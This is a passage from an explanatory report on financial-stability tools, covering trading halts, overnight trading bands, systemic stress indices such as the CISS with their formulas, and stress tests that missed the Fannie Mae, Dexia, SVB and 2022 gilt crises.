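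Halts were only part of the cause. Gerig and Murphy found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to be paused as those with the smallest, and funds with the largest drops in waiting orders were five times as likely as those with the smallest. Buyers also disappeared from a big fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, even though all the shares it holds had opened on time. The pauses probably worsened a shortage of buyers that heavy selling had begun.

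The market-wide circuit breaker, meanwhile, relied on an index that included old prices. S&P calculated the index from trades on each share's main exchange, and used the previous Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened there. If half an index is down 8% and the other half still shows Friday's prices, the index appears to be down only 4%. According to a summary of an SEC study in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the published S&P 500 fell by no more than 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. No market-wide halt followed, but market makers told NYSE that they had bought less because they feared one. This is a magnet effect caused by reduced buying rather than increased selling.

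Exchanges later changed how they set reference prices and reopen paused shares. Financial Advisor's *ETFs, Flash Crashes and the Blame Game* quotes a market participant who says the market has become more resilient since then.

### What people can do in 15 minutes

A trading halt can give people time to think during an event that runs at machine speed, although it does not forecast one. The steep part of the 2010 crash lasted less than five minutes. A 15-minute halt partway through would have given traders more than three times as long to check prices, find cash and place orders. Detection takes about a second and the first response is automatic, so people can use almost all of the extra time.

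A trading halt helps most when a price has dropped because buyers have briefly disappeared. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare such falls to bank runs, in which people rush to get out because others may do so first. A halt gives buyers time to return. Halts proposed for AI trading rely on much the same reasoning.

A pause does much less when investors have a good reason to sell. In March 2020, they were reacting to a pandemic, and the S&P 500 closed below the 7% threshold on three of the four days with trading halts. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen asked whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during such a fundamental shock. The official response took days, much longer than the halts lasted. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to almost zero on 15 March and announced support for short-term lending on 17 March.

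### Trading that continues elsewhere

The time a halt provides is also less useful if trading can move to another market, as it did with Accenture shares in 2010. A halt therefore has to cover every market where people can sell the same asset or a close substitute.

That became harder on 6 December 2026, when several American exchanges began trading from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They now close for only one hour on weekdays, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reports. Nasdaq extended its hours partly to compete with digital-asset platforms that never close, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026).

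Protection is looser at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets a fixed overnight band based on two reference prices, the official close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and is at $96 by 7:45, it can trade anywhere between $76.80 and $120 overnight. Trading does not pause automatically when the share reaches the edge of the band. The share's main exchange may halt trading, but the halt then lasts until the night session ends at 4 a.m., when more buyers and sellers are likely to be present.

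A halt called at 9:30 p.m. would therefore last six and a half hours. The magnet effect implies that borrowers would have a much stronger reason to sell before such a halt than before a 15-minute pause, but they would not know exactly at what price the exchange would halt trading.

The market-wide circuit breaker does not start until 9:30 a.m. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver also calls for coordinated halts across shares and futures before the opening. Under limits that CME adopted in 2020, S&P 500 futures cannot fall more than 7% overnight, whereas a single share can fall 20%. After bad news at 2 a.m., investors who could no longer sell futures might sell shares instead, in a market with few buyers. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of share volume between April and June 2026, which limits the danger for now.

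The SEC approved these bands as a temporary measure while the exchanges gather evidence for a permanent version. The exchanges' first report on the results should cover January to March 2027.

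## Systemic risk dashboards and how often they are updated

A systemic risk dashboard is a regularly updated set of indicators of strain across the whole financial system. Its publishers need between a day and several months to update it, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading within a second because it monitors a single price or index. Some of the dashboard's indicators track weaknesses that build up over years, while others measure current market stress. Before 2008, the indicators showed weaknesses building up while market stress was low.

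### The main dashboards and their schedules

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, has one of the broadest dashboards. The July 2026 issue (ESRB, 2026) contains about 70 indicators in eight groups, from unemployment and house prices to the finances of clearing houses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers. It opens with a disclaimer that the dashboard is "not an early-warning system". A new issue is due every quarter, one week after the board adopts it, according to the ESRB's *Publications & research* page. Staff produced the July issue on 12 June, and the ESRB released it on 2 July.

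The US Office of Financial Research (OFR), which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, produces a Financial Stress Index that combines 33 market variables, such as bond yields and share valuations. It calculates the index after every trading day and publishes it two business days later. The OFR used to complement the index with a quarterly heat map of 58 potential weaknesses, intended to give early warning. According to its *Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor* page, the office discontinued the heat map after the fourth quarter of 2019, so the heat map had no reading for the quarter when the pandemic struck.

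The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), which also appears on the first page of charts in the ESRB dashboard. The ECB releases the original version each Monday with the previous week's figures and a newer version daily with the previous day's, according to its *Composite indicator of systemic stress (CISS)* page.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes the credit-to-GDP gap, but the statistics behind it arrive slowly. FRED republishes a closely related BIS series, *Credit to Private Non-Financial Sector by Banks, Adjusted for Breaks*. When the BIS updated that series on 16 March 2026, the data ran only to September 2025.

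| Indicator | What it measures | Updated | Publication lag | Horizon of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB dashboard | About 70 indicators of debt, markets, banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses | Quarterly | About three weeks after production; some of the data are older | Mixed |
| CISS, original | Stress in five parts of the euro-area financial system | Weekly | Up to a week | The present |
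| CISS, newer version | The same parts, with revised weights | Daily | One day | The present |
| OFR stress index | Stress in global markets | Daily | Two business days | The present |
| OFR vulnerabilities monitor | 58 potential weaknesses in the American system | Quarterly until the end of 2019 | Discontinued | Early warning, with no fixed date |
| Credit-to-GDP gap | Borrowing compared with its trend | Quarterly | About five and a half months | Up to about three years |

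In *A View on Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook explains that authorities want slow measures as well as fast ones because weaknesses build up over years and then tend to give way in a short period of stress.

### How the ECB's indicator combines 15 signs of stress

Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012) designed the original CISS as a coincident indicator. They wanted it to react most strongly when stress spreads across many markets at once, because such stress does the most harm to the wider economy.

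They start with three measures for each of five parts of the financial system: money markets, bonds, shares, financial firms and foreign exchange. Most are either volatilities or spreads, which are gaps between a risky interest rate and a safer one. One measure for shares is the loss from the recent peak:

*loss = 1 − (current index / highest index in the past two years)*

If the index is at 80 and its two-year high was 100, the loss is 0.2.

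Holló and colleagues convert each measure to a rank between 0 and 1 so that they can compare different measures, such as a loss of 0.2 and a spread of half a percentage point. The rank is the share of all readings so far that were no higher than the current one. A spread that is at least as high as 468 out of 520 weekly readings gets 0.9. A new record gets 1, whether it is slightly above the old record or three times as high. This stops one extreme reading from dominating the index but discards information about how extreme it was.

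The average of the three ranks gives the stress level for that part of the system. For example, ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give a stress level of 0.90.

The last step borrows from portfolio theory. An investor's shares are riskier together if they tend to fall together, so the risk of a portfolio depends on the correlations between them. Holló and colleagues treat stress in the same way. With two equally weighted markets whose stress levels are *a* and *b*, the index is

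*index = (a/2)² + (b/2)² + 2 × correlation × (a/2) × (b/2)*

With five markets there is one such cross-term for each of the ten pairs. Four cases with two markets show the effect:

| Stress in market 1 | Stress in market 2 | Average stress | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

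The first two cases have the same average stress, but the index is twice as high when both markets share the stress. In the last two cases, correlation alone raises the index from 0.41 to 0.73.

The correlation has to be estimated from past weeks, and this slows the index down. Each week, the method subtracts 0.5 from both stress levels and multiplies the results. The product is positive if both markets are on the same side of 0.5 and negative if they are on opposite sides. The running covariance is then

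*new covariance = 0.93 × old covariance + 0.07 × latest product*

The method updates each market's variance the same way, then calculates the correlation by dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances.

Suppose two markets have been uncorrelated, with stress levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then both stress levels jump to 0.9 and stay there. After one week, the estimated correlation is only 0.13 and the index is 0.46. After four weeks, the estimated correlation is 0.39 and the index is 0.56. The estimated correlation takes 11 weeks to reach 0.7.

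Chavleishvili and Kremer (2021), in *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth*, describe the newer version of the CISS, which updates every trading day and replaces 0.93 with 0.85. In the same example, the correlation passes 0.7 after five trading days. The new version also gives all 15 measures equal weight and correlates them without first averaging them by market. At least 13 other authorities, including the Bank of England and the People's Bank of China, have based their own stress indices on the CISS design.

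The correlation weights can make the index understate stress that stays in one market. If one market remained at 0.9 and the other at 0.3 for long enough, the estimated correlation would approach −1 and the index would fall to 0.09, below the 0.12 it would show for two fairly calm markets, both at 0.35 and perfectly correlated. A supervisor who looked only at the total could miss a severe problem that had not yet spread, so the stress levels of the separate markets are worth watching too.

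### A slow measure of borrowing

International guidelines tie an extra capital buffer for banks to the credit-to-GDP gap. According to SEACEN, a research centre run by Asian central banks, the guidelines suggest that banks start building the buffer when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points, and that the buffer reach its maximum of 2.5 percentage points when the gap reaches 10.

The trend comes from a statistical filter that uses only data available at the time. Lof and Jylhä show that the gap is almost the same as the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters, so it roughly measures how much faster credit has grown than output over four years.

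Economists disagree about how quickly the trend should adapt. The standard filter adapts very slowly, so after a long boom the trend stays high and the gap can be deeply negative for years, even if borrowing has started to rise again. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in a study for the Bank of Finland, tested the filter on 15 countries over almost 150 years and found that a much more flexible trend predicted crises best. The 2008 crisis did not dominate that result. VoxEU's *The BIS credit-to-GDP gap and its critiques* finds no compelling reason to change the standard version, arguing that a signal's stability over time trades off against its value as an early warning. The long record in Kauko and Tölö's study is a good reason to at least publish a faster-adapting gap alongside the official one.

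The publication lag uses up much of the warning time. If the gap crosses its threshold two years before a crisis, the figures come out five and a half months later, and the second quarter's figures confirm the signal three months after that. Banks then need a year to raise the capital, which leaves supervisors three and a half months to decide. If the gap crosses its threshold only 18 months before the crisis, banks will not have raised the capital in time.

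### Performance before 2008

The credit gap, the slow measure, did better before 2008. Aldasoro and colleagues found that in Britain it gave a signal ahead of the 2007 crisis, along with some false alarms.

Stress indices, by contrast, indicated little stress before the crisis. Chavleishvili and Kremer show that volatility and risk premiums were persistently low in practically every market, with most of the 15 measures at or below the 30th percentile of their history. If all 15 are at the 30th percentile (0.3), the index cannot exceed 0.09, whatever the correlations between them. Kubitza's *Tackling the Volatility Paradox* sets out an explanation from economic theory. Calm markets encourage borrowing and risk-taking, so the system becomes more fragile while volatility is low. Kubitza suggests monitoring how long one firm's losses continue to raise risk in the rest of the system. In data from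 50 countries over more than 30 years, this period became shorter before crises.

The economist Jon Danielsson is harsher in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, where he calls the CISS too low before a crisis and too high after it. He points out that it peaked in December 2008, when the damage was already obvious, and stood at only 0.05 in August 2017, which he takes as a claim that the world was very safe. He is right that the index is too low before a crisis if anyone uses it as a forecast, but its designers never offered it as one. Markets were also under severe stress in December 2008, when the index was high. The slow correlation weights may have contributed to the late peak, which came about 11 weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September.

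The 2008 crisis was not a fully independent test of the CISS. Holló and colleagues calculated the ranks from 2002 onwards using only data that a user would have had at the time. However, they weighted each market by its effect on industrial production in a sample that included the crisis, and they chose the 15 measures with the crisis in mind. The newer version drops those weights, but its designers also knew about the crisis.

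More recent tests measure how well stress indices detect trouble as it happens. Review of Finance's *CISS of death* (2025), a summary of an article by Chavleishvili and Kremer, reports that the CISS beat other financial indicators at estimating the current risk of very weak growth, including on data not used to fit the model. Every American recession in the data coincided with high stress, but some periods of high stress had no recession. *The OFR Financial Stress Index* (2019) compares the OFR's index with the dates of government interventions between 2000 and 2018 and finds that it performed well. Governments often intervene because markets are visibly in trouble, so this comparison tests whether the index detects existing stress, not whether it gives early warning.

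An index can also mislead because of errors in its construction. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland discontinued its stress index in 2016 after finding that such errors had overstated stress in the property and securitisation markets. *Financial Stress Index*, by Oet, Bianco and colleagues, now carries an advisory to treat results based on the index with caution.

### Performance in March 2020

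The pandemic was a new test for both kinds of indicator. Figures for global bank lending suggest that a slow measure of credit reacted mostly after the shock. The table uses the FRED series and the simple four-year change that Lof and Jylhä found to be nearly equivalent to the gap. It covers only bank loans and lumps many countries together, so it is an illustration and not the official measure:

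| Quarter | Bank credit as a percentage of GDP | Change over four years, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2007 | 74.6 | +6.5 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 91.0 | +3.7 |
| Third quarter of 2020 | 100.0 | +11.8 |

The largest signal came after the shock. Output had collapsed, which raises the ratio of credit to output even if nobody borrows more, and many firms had borrowed to survive. A supervisor who followed this ratio mechanically would have asked banks to build up capital during a recession.

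Economists built the gap to detect credit booms that end in banking crises, and no credit statistic could have predicted a virus, so it would be unfair to count March 2020 as a simple failure of the gap. One slow indicator had picked up at least some of the weaknesses that made the market reaction worse. Cook says that the Federal Reserve had noted in its twice-yearly stability reports since 2019 that large trades were becoming harder to make without moving prices. In March 2020, trading in US government bonds became much more difficult than volatility would normally explain.

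The stress indices responded strongly, but not early. The OFR index, where zero is average stress, stood at 10.3 on 19 March 2020, according to CEIC's *United States OFR Financial Stress Index*, compared with −2.8 on 24 December 2025. By 19 March, circuit breakers had already halted US share trading four times and the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to almost zero. On its present schedule, the OFR would have published that day's reading on 23 March.

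Chavleishvili and Kremer also found a huge initial surge in the CISS during the pandemic, but in their model financial stress explained only a small part of that recession, whereas it was the main cause of the 2008 one. A high reading confirms that markets are under strain but doesn't show whether the strain comes from inside the financial system, and the remedy may depend on the source.

### Borrowing outside the banks

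Both kinds of indicator are least informative where banks are not involved. According to ALFRED, an archive of data releases, the BIS counts credit from every type of lender, so the total used for the gap includes loans from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. But the total does not show who made each loan, how much the lender had borrowed, or whether a bank had financed the lender. Two countries with the same gap could therefore have very different chances of a chain of forced sales.

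Dashboards fill only part of this gap. The July 2026 issue of the ESRB's dashboard charts the total assets of investment funds and how easily they could meet short-term debts. It also charts banks' leverage, meaning how much they borrow relative to their own capital, but it has no chart of hedge funds' leverage and none devoted to private credit. Its figures on clearing houses come from the clearing houses, and the ESRB has not verified them. When the ESRB released the issue, it warned that advanced AI models had increased cyber risk to the financial system, but none of the dashboard's indicators measures that risk.

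Cook describes how borrowing can build up in layers. A private equity firm may own a company that borrows from a private credit fund, which may itself borrow from a bank. The debt on each balance sheet can look manageable even though a loss at the company can pass up the whole chain. She asks researchers to build such chains into economic models, which suggests that central banks cannot yet estimate the combined effect with much confidence.

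Infrequent or late reporting adds to the problem. If a hedge fund reports its positions only at the end of each quarter, it can build a large position in the first month and lose it in the second without either event appearing in the data. In the opening example, a regulator who received the ten funds' selling rules three months late might be looking at triggers the funds no longer used.

### Faster data in 2025 and 2026

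Faster collection has helped most with prices and short-term funding. As of September 2026, OFR's *Promoting financial stability* page listed daily updates for its stress index and its short-term funding monitor. It listed monthly updates for money market funds, monthly and quarterly updates for hedge funds, and quarterly updates for the systemic risk scores of the largest banks. In 2013 Adrian and colleagues noted that the public had to wait two months to see what money market funds held. The BIS credit figures of March 2026 were more than two months old.

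The market turmoil of April 2025 shows how timely information can help. After unexpected tariff announcements, the main American share indices fell to almost 20% below their February peaks, and more than half of that loss came in seven days. The VIX volatility index closed at its highest levels since the start of the pandemic. A stress index alone could not have shown whether this was a sharp repricing or the start of a cascade.

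Evidence on trading and funding was more informative. Cook reports that investors closed some leveraged bets on interest rates in an orderly way, and that officials found no sign of a rush out of the basis trade. In this trade, hedge funds borrow heavily to exploit small price differences between government bonds and bond futures. Mutual funds met large withdrawals without disrupting the corporate bond market. Funding markets kept functioning, which probably explains much of the calm. The Federal Reserve published its stability report, with information up to 11 April, before the end of the month.

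Updating this quickly helps a central bank decide whether to intervene during an episode that lasts days or weeks. It does not provide earlier warning, because prices had shown no sign of trouble beforehand. Monthly hedge fund data could provide that warning by showing a crowded trade before anyone has to sell, but they would be too slow to track the selling once it began.

### When people act on the indicators

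Critics object that early-warning indicators stop working once people act on them. Part of this problem is record-keeping. Suppose the credit gap crosses its threshold ten times and five crises would follow if nobody acted. If supervisors respond every time and prevent three of them, the record shows two crises after ten warnings. The indicator then seems much worse, although it detects danger as well as before. A researcher can correct for this only by recording what the supervisors did, and ideally by comparing them with supervisors elsewhere who had the same signal and did nothing.

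Chavleishvili and Kremer point out a related difficulty with stress indices, which is that they measure stress after any government support has taken effect. If a central bank promises to buy bonds, spreads narrow and the index falls, even though the borrowers may be as weak as before. If the central bank then mistakes the lower figure for recovery and withdraws its support, the stress could quickly return.

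Regulators create capital buffers so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending in a crisis. A coincident indicator such as the CISS is therefore reasonably well suited to timing their release. Danielsson warns against using the CISS this way, arguing that capital would then fall just when it should be rising. But the greater danger comes in quiet years, when a supervisor could take a low reading to mean that there is no need to build a buffer.

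The objection is strongest when the activity can move elsewhere. Adrian and colleagues expected tighter rules for American banks to raise the cost of traditional banking and push some lending towards less regulated firms. An indicator based on bank loans would then fall while total borrowing stayed the same. Such shifts affect the credit gap less because it includes all lenders, but leverage inside a private fund can still grow without changing it. Supervisors who tighten a rule therefore need to watch where the business is likely to go, often to firms that report the least data with the longest delays.

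## Crises that stress tests missed

Several financial institutions have got into serious trouble after passing a stress test, before having to take one, or when the shock was larger than anyone had tested. Four episodes left enough records to compare the tests with the live data of the time: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, the bank Dexia in 2011, British pension funds in 2022 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Useful live data existed in every case, but an authority acted on it in time only in the British one.

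### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to use a stress test to set part of their capital requirement. The test took effect in 2002, after almost ten years of preparation. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

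By their reported figures, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress tests in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

To pass, each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus 30% for management and operational risks. The test assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, rising by 2% over the first two and a half years and then falling by 11% from their peak. The early rise made the test much easier, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. After 2006, national prices fell by almost 18% without rising first.

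*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) traces much of the failure to OFHEO's model of mortgage defaults, which OFHEO had estimated from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated. In data from before 2000, borrowers with a deposit of less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with a deposit of over 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Even with the true future path of house prices as an input, the old model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but 2% to 2.5% did.

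They then recalculated the capital requirement for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. They kept OFHEO's house-price scenario but re-estimated the default model every quarter with recent loan records. A third version also included local house prices, unemployment, credit scores and whether borrowers had documented their income:

| Default model | First quarter above the legal minimum of 0.45% | Capital needed when the government took over |
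|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra data | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

On roughly $3.9 trillion of these mortgages, 3.7% is about $144 billion, compared with $20 billion under the original model. When Frame and colleagues also replaced OFHEO's house-price scenario with the actual fall in prices, the most detailed model showed a capital shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

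The live data in this case were ordinary loan records. They would have improved OFHEO's stress test rather than replaced it, but OFHEO did not use them this way. The law required it to publish the whole model, so any change had to go through a cumbersome rule-making process. Publication also let everyone see how out of date the model was.

The two years of warning are probably optimistic. Frame and colleagues count a default only after a foreclosure is complete, but date it back to the last payment, so a supervisor at the time might have seen some of the increase later than it appears in their data. The actual fall in house prices was also unknown in 2006. With OFHEO's own scenario, the best model would have given about 14 months of warning, and the companies would have needed much of that to raise capital. They would have had to sell shares, raise their fees or guarantee fewer loans while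 the housing market was already falling, which could have made the crisis worse.

Even the improved test covered only loans the companies already held or guaranteed, because it assumed they would do no new business. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the recalculated results imply that the companies could have survived the same housing crash with no capital had it come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. More recent data on existing loans could not have revealed the risk in loans the companies had yet to buy.

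### Dexia, 2011

The European Banking Authority published the results of a stress test of 90 banks on 15 July 2011, during the European government-debt crisis. The scenario specified more than 70 economic and financial variables over two years, including a 15% fall in euro-area share prices. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, but it needed a government rescue in October 2011 and another in November 2012.

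The EBA calculated each bank's shortage of capital at the end of the scenario as

*official shortfall = 5% of risk-weighted assets − capital*

and counted a negative result as zero. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets after multiplying each by a regulatory weight, which is meant to reflect its risk. At a weight of 100%, €100 billion of company loans requires €5 billion of capital. The same amount of government bonds with a weight of zero requires none. Risky government bonds made up almost a third of Dexia's balance sheet, and the bank had financed them largely with short-term debt, which lenders could refuse to renew.

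*Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Acharya, Engle and Pierret, 2014) compared the official stress test results with SRISK, which uses share prices to estimate how much capital a bank would need to raise in a crisis, defined as a 40% fall in the stock market over six months. Researchers at New York University update SRISK every week on V-Lab, a public website.

The calculation starts with the current market value of the bank's shares, *M*, and the fraction of that value that shareholders would lose in the crisis, *L*. The shares would then be worth (1 − *L*) × *M*. The bank's debt, *D*, is assumed to stay the same. If the bank should have capital equal to a fraction *k* of its debt and share value combined, the shortage is

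*SRISK = k × [D + (1 − L) × M] − (1 − L) × M*

which simplifies to

*SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − L) × M*

For European banks, *k* is 5.5%. To estimate *L*, V-Lab looks at how much a bank's shares lose on average on days when the world stock market falls by more than 2%, and extends this to six months:

*L = 1 − exp(−18 × average loss on such days)*

A bank might have €500 billion of debt and shares worth €20 billion, which lose an average of 4% on bad days. *L*, the fraction of their value the shares would lose in the crisis, is about 0.51, so they would then be worth €9.7 billion. The bank would need 5.5% of €509.7 billion, or €28 billion, leaving a shortfall, its SRISK, of €18.3 billion. If its share price halves next week, SRISK rises to €22.9 billion, but the official figure cannot change until the next test.

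For the European banks that appear in both sets of results, the official shortfall in 2011 was €1.2 billion, while SRISK, calculated from data for the end of 2010, was €886 billion. The banks that appeared weakest on one measure tended to appear strongest on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between SRISK and the official surplus or shortfall. Dexia was in the safest quarter by the official risk weights and the riskiest quarter by V-Lab's market-based equivalent.

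Much of this gap comes from risk weights rather than share prices. When Acharya and colleagues recalculated the official shortfall with a 5.5% requirement on total assets instead of risk-weighted ones, it grew from €1.2 billion to €390 billion, and its rank correlation with SRISK changed from −0.79 to +0.68. The EBA could have made that calculation from the balance sheets it already had. Raising the requirement to 9% of risk-weighted assets would have produced a shortfall of €139 billion but still shown Dexia with more capital than required.

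The market measure was also only slightly better than the official capital ratio at predicting which banks' shares would perform worst over the next six months. Its rank correlation with their returns was 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the ratio. It was far better than the official risk weights at predicting which shares would be most volatile, with a correlation of 0.54 against −0.14. But as with VPIN, the measure of one-sided trading, this test favours an indicator that already reflects recent price swings.

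SRISK is itself a scenario-based stress test, though a very simple one that its designers can rerun weekly with live data. It does not show why a bank is weak and cannot cover banks without traded shares. A supervisor who tied capital requirements to it would also demand the most capital when share prices were low and capital was hardest to raise.

A stronger signal might not have led to action in July 2011. European governments had no clear plan to provide capital to banks that failed the stress test, so regulators could not safely fail many of them. In December, two months after Dexia's rescue, the EBA asked banks for an extra €115 billion of capital, compared with the total shortfall of €2.5 billion found by the July test.

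### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Between 2019 and 2021, its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion as customers deposited money they had raised from investors. Most deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

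Supervisors knew about many of SVB's weaknesses. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had breached its own long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers responded to a breach by changing their assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits. They also removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates.

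From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough available cash to survive heavy withdrawals. Managers arranged some extra funding but also switched to less cautious assumptions. Both SVB and its supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the shortfall broke the liquidity rules and that supervisors should have demanded immediate action.

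Some of the monitoring used the wrong measure. A standard indicator for smaller banks was the share of assets funded by "core" deposits, which are supposed to be stable. SVB scored well because the definition included large, uninsured accounts from which customers could withdraw money at any time. Supervisors also took comfort from the bank's good profits and from the fact that its poor risk management had not caused losses, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review (SVBFG was SVB's parent company).

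Silicon Valley Bank failed before the Federal Reserve had stress tested it. The first test was due in 2024, but under earlier rules the tests would have started in 2020. A 2018 change in the law had also ended the bank's obligation to run its own annual stress test of its capital.

An earlier capital test might not have helped. Many stress scenarios assume a deep recession, when interest rates usually fall, but SVB was vulnerable to rising rates. Its main capital ratio was 12.1% at the end of 2022, and counting unrealised losses on its available-for-sale securities would have lowered it only to 10.4%.

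Under a stricter liquidity rule, SVB would have shown a clear shortfall. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the money it would expect to lose in a 30-day crisis, and must be at least 100%. SVB had sent supervisors monthly liquidity data since January 2022. Based on those data, its ratio under the full rule was 73% in September 2022 and 83% in February 2023. Under the weaker rule for banks of its type, which did not yet apply to SVB, the ratio was about 102% in both months. The same data could therefore give a clear warning or none, depending on a threshold that regulators had set years before.

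On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The next day, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and the California regulator closed the bank that day. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85% of deposits.

Earlier bank runs were much slower than the one on SVB. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that Wachovia lost about $10 billion over eight days in 2008 and Washington Mutual $19 billion over 16 days. Both averaged about $1.2 billion a day, so money left SVB more than 30 times as fast. SVB's customers shared the same investors and read the same social media, and each had good reason to withdraw their money before the others did.

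Real-time signals did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), although slower-moving ones gave enough warning. The bank first failed its own liquidity test eight months before the run, but supervisors used up nearly all of that lead time gathering evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

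The withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) were a fast signal, but they left only about a day to respond. SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022 and did not have the necessary collateral and procedures in place. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have prevented the failure but could have made it more orderly. To meet the full liquidity rule in February 2023, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, a tenth of what customers withdrew or were about to withdraw.

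Sources disagree about how much weaker regulation contributed to SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* say that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made SVB more resilient. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. Higher rates caused the losses on SVB's securities, but they do not explain why its managers had removed the hedges or why its supervisors took so long to respond.

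### British government bonds, September 2022

Six months before SVB failed, the Bank of England had less than a day to stop a collapse in the market for gilts (British government bonds). The pressure came from liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which help pension funds match their investments to the pensions they owe. Cunliffe (2022), then the deputy governor for financial stability, gave an almost hour-by-hour account in a letter to Parliament the following week.

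An LDI fund borrows money to buy more long-term gilts than its investors have paid for. Suppose it owns £100 of gilts and has borrowed £50, which leaves a cushion of £50. If rising yields cut gilt prices by 30%, the gilts are worth £70 and the cushion shrinks to £20. The fund now owns gilts worth 3.5 times its cushion, up from twice. To restore the original ratio, it must either sell £30 of gilts or obtain £15 from the pension funds that invest in it. When many funds sell together, prices fall further and the cushions shrink again.

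A pension fund could be better off overall after such a fall in bond prices, because higher yields reduce the present value of the pensions it owes by even more. The danger came from many solvent investors needing cash at the same time. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds that pooled money from many small pension schemes had the greatest difficulty, because they could not collect new money quickly.

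In 2018, the Bank of England examined whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most heavily could meet demands for cash if interest rates suddenly rose by up to 1 percentage point. That was a severe assumption by historical standards, because the largest daily rise in 30-year gilt yields since 2000 had been 0.29 points. But in September 2022, 30-year yields rose by 1.6 points in a few days.

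The 2018 exercise was also narrow. Cunliffe says the Bank assessed whether schemes could pay, not what would happen to gilt prices if they all sold. He later confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the Bank had not stress-tested the LDI funds themselves, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*. The Bank did not regulate these funds, most of which were based abroad. It had worked with the regulators of pension schemes and fund managers to improve monitoring, including through a 2019 survey of pension schemes.

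The crisis began after the government announced large tax cuts on Friday 23 September. The next few days went as follows:

| Day | Long-term gilt yields, in percentage points | What fund managers told the Bank | What the Bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 September | Up 0.3 | First concerns about what would happen if conditions persisted | Monitored markets and continued over the weekend |
| Monday 26 September | Up about 0.5 | Increasingly serious warnings of forced sales, implying at least £50 billion | Published a statement from the governor |
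| Tuesday 27 September | Down 0.2 in the morning, then up 0.67 by evening | Morning: sales might be more orderly. Evening: several funds would probably start winding up the next day | Briefed its Financial Policy Committee, then designed an intervention overnight |
| Wednesday 28 September | Down more than 1 after the announcement | | Announced gilt purchases in the late morning |

The Bank had almost five days to act after the first concerns arose, but only about 16 hours after the warning that funds were about to fail. The market improved briefly on Tuesday morning, which made the live information falsely reassuring. An official who waited for a second day of calm or trouble would have acted too late.

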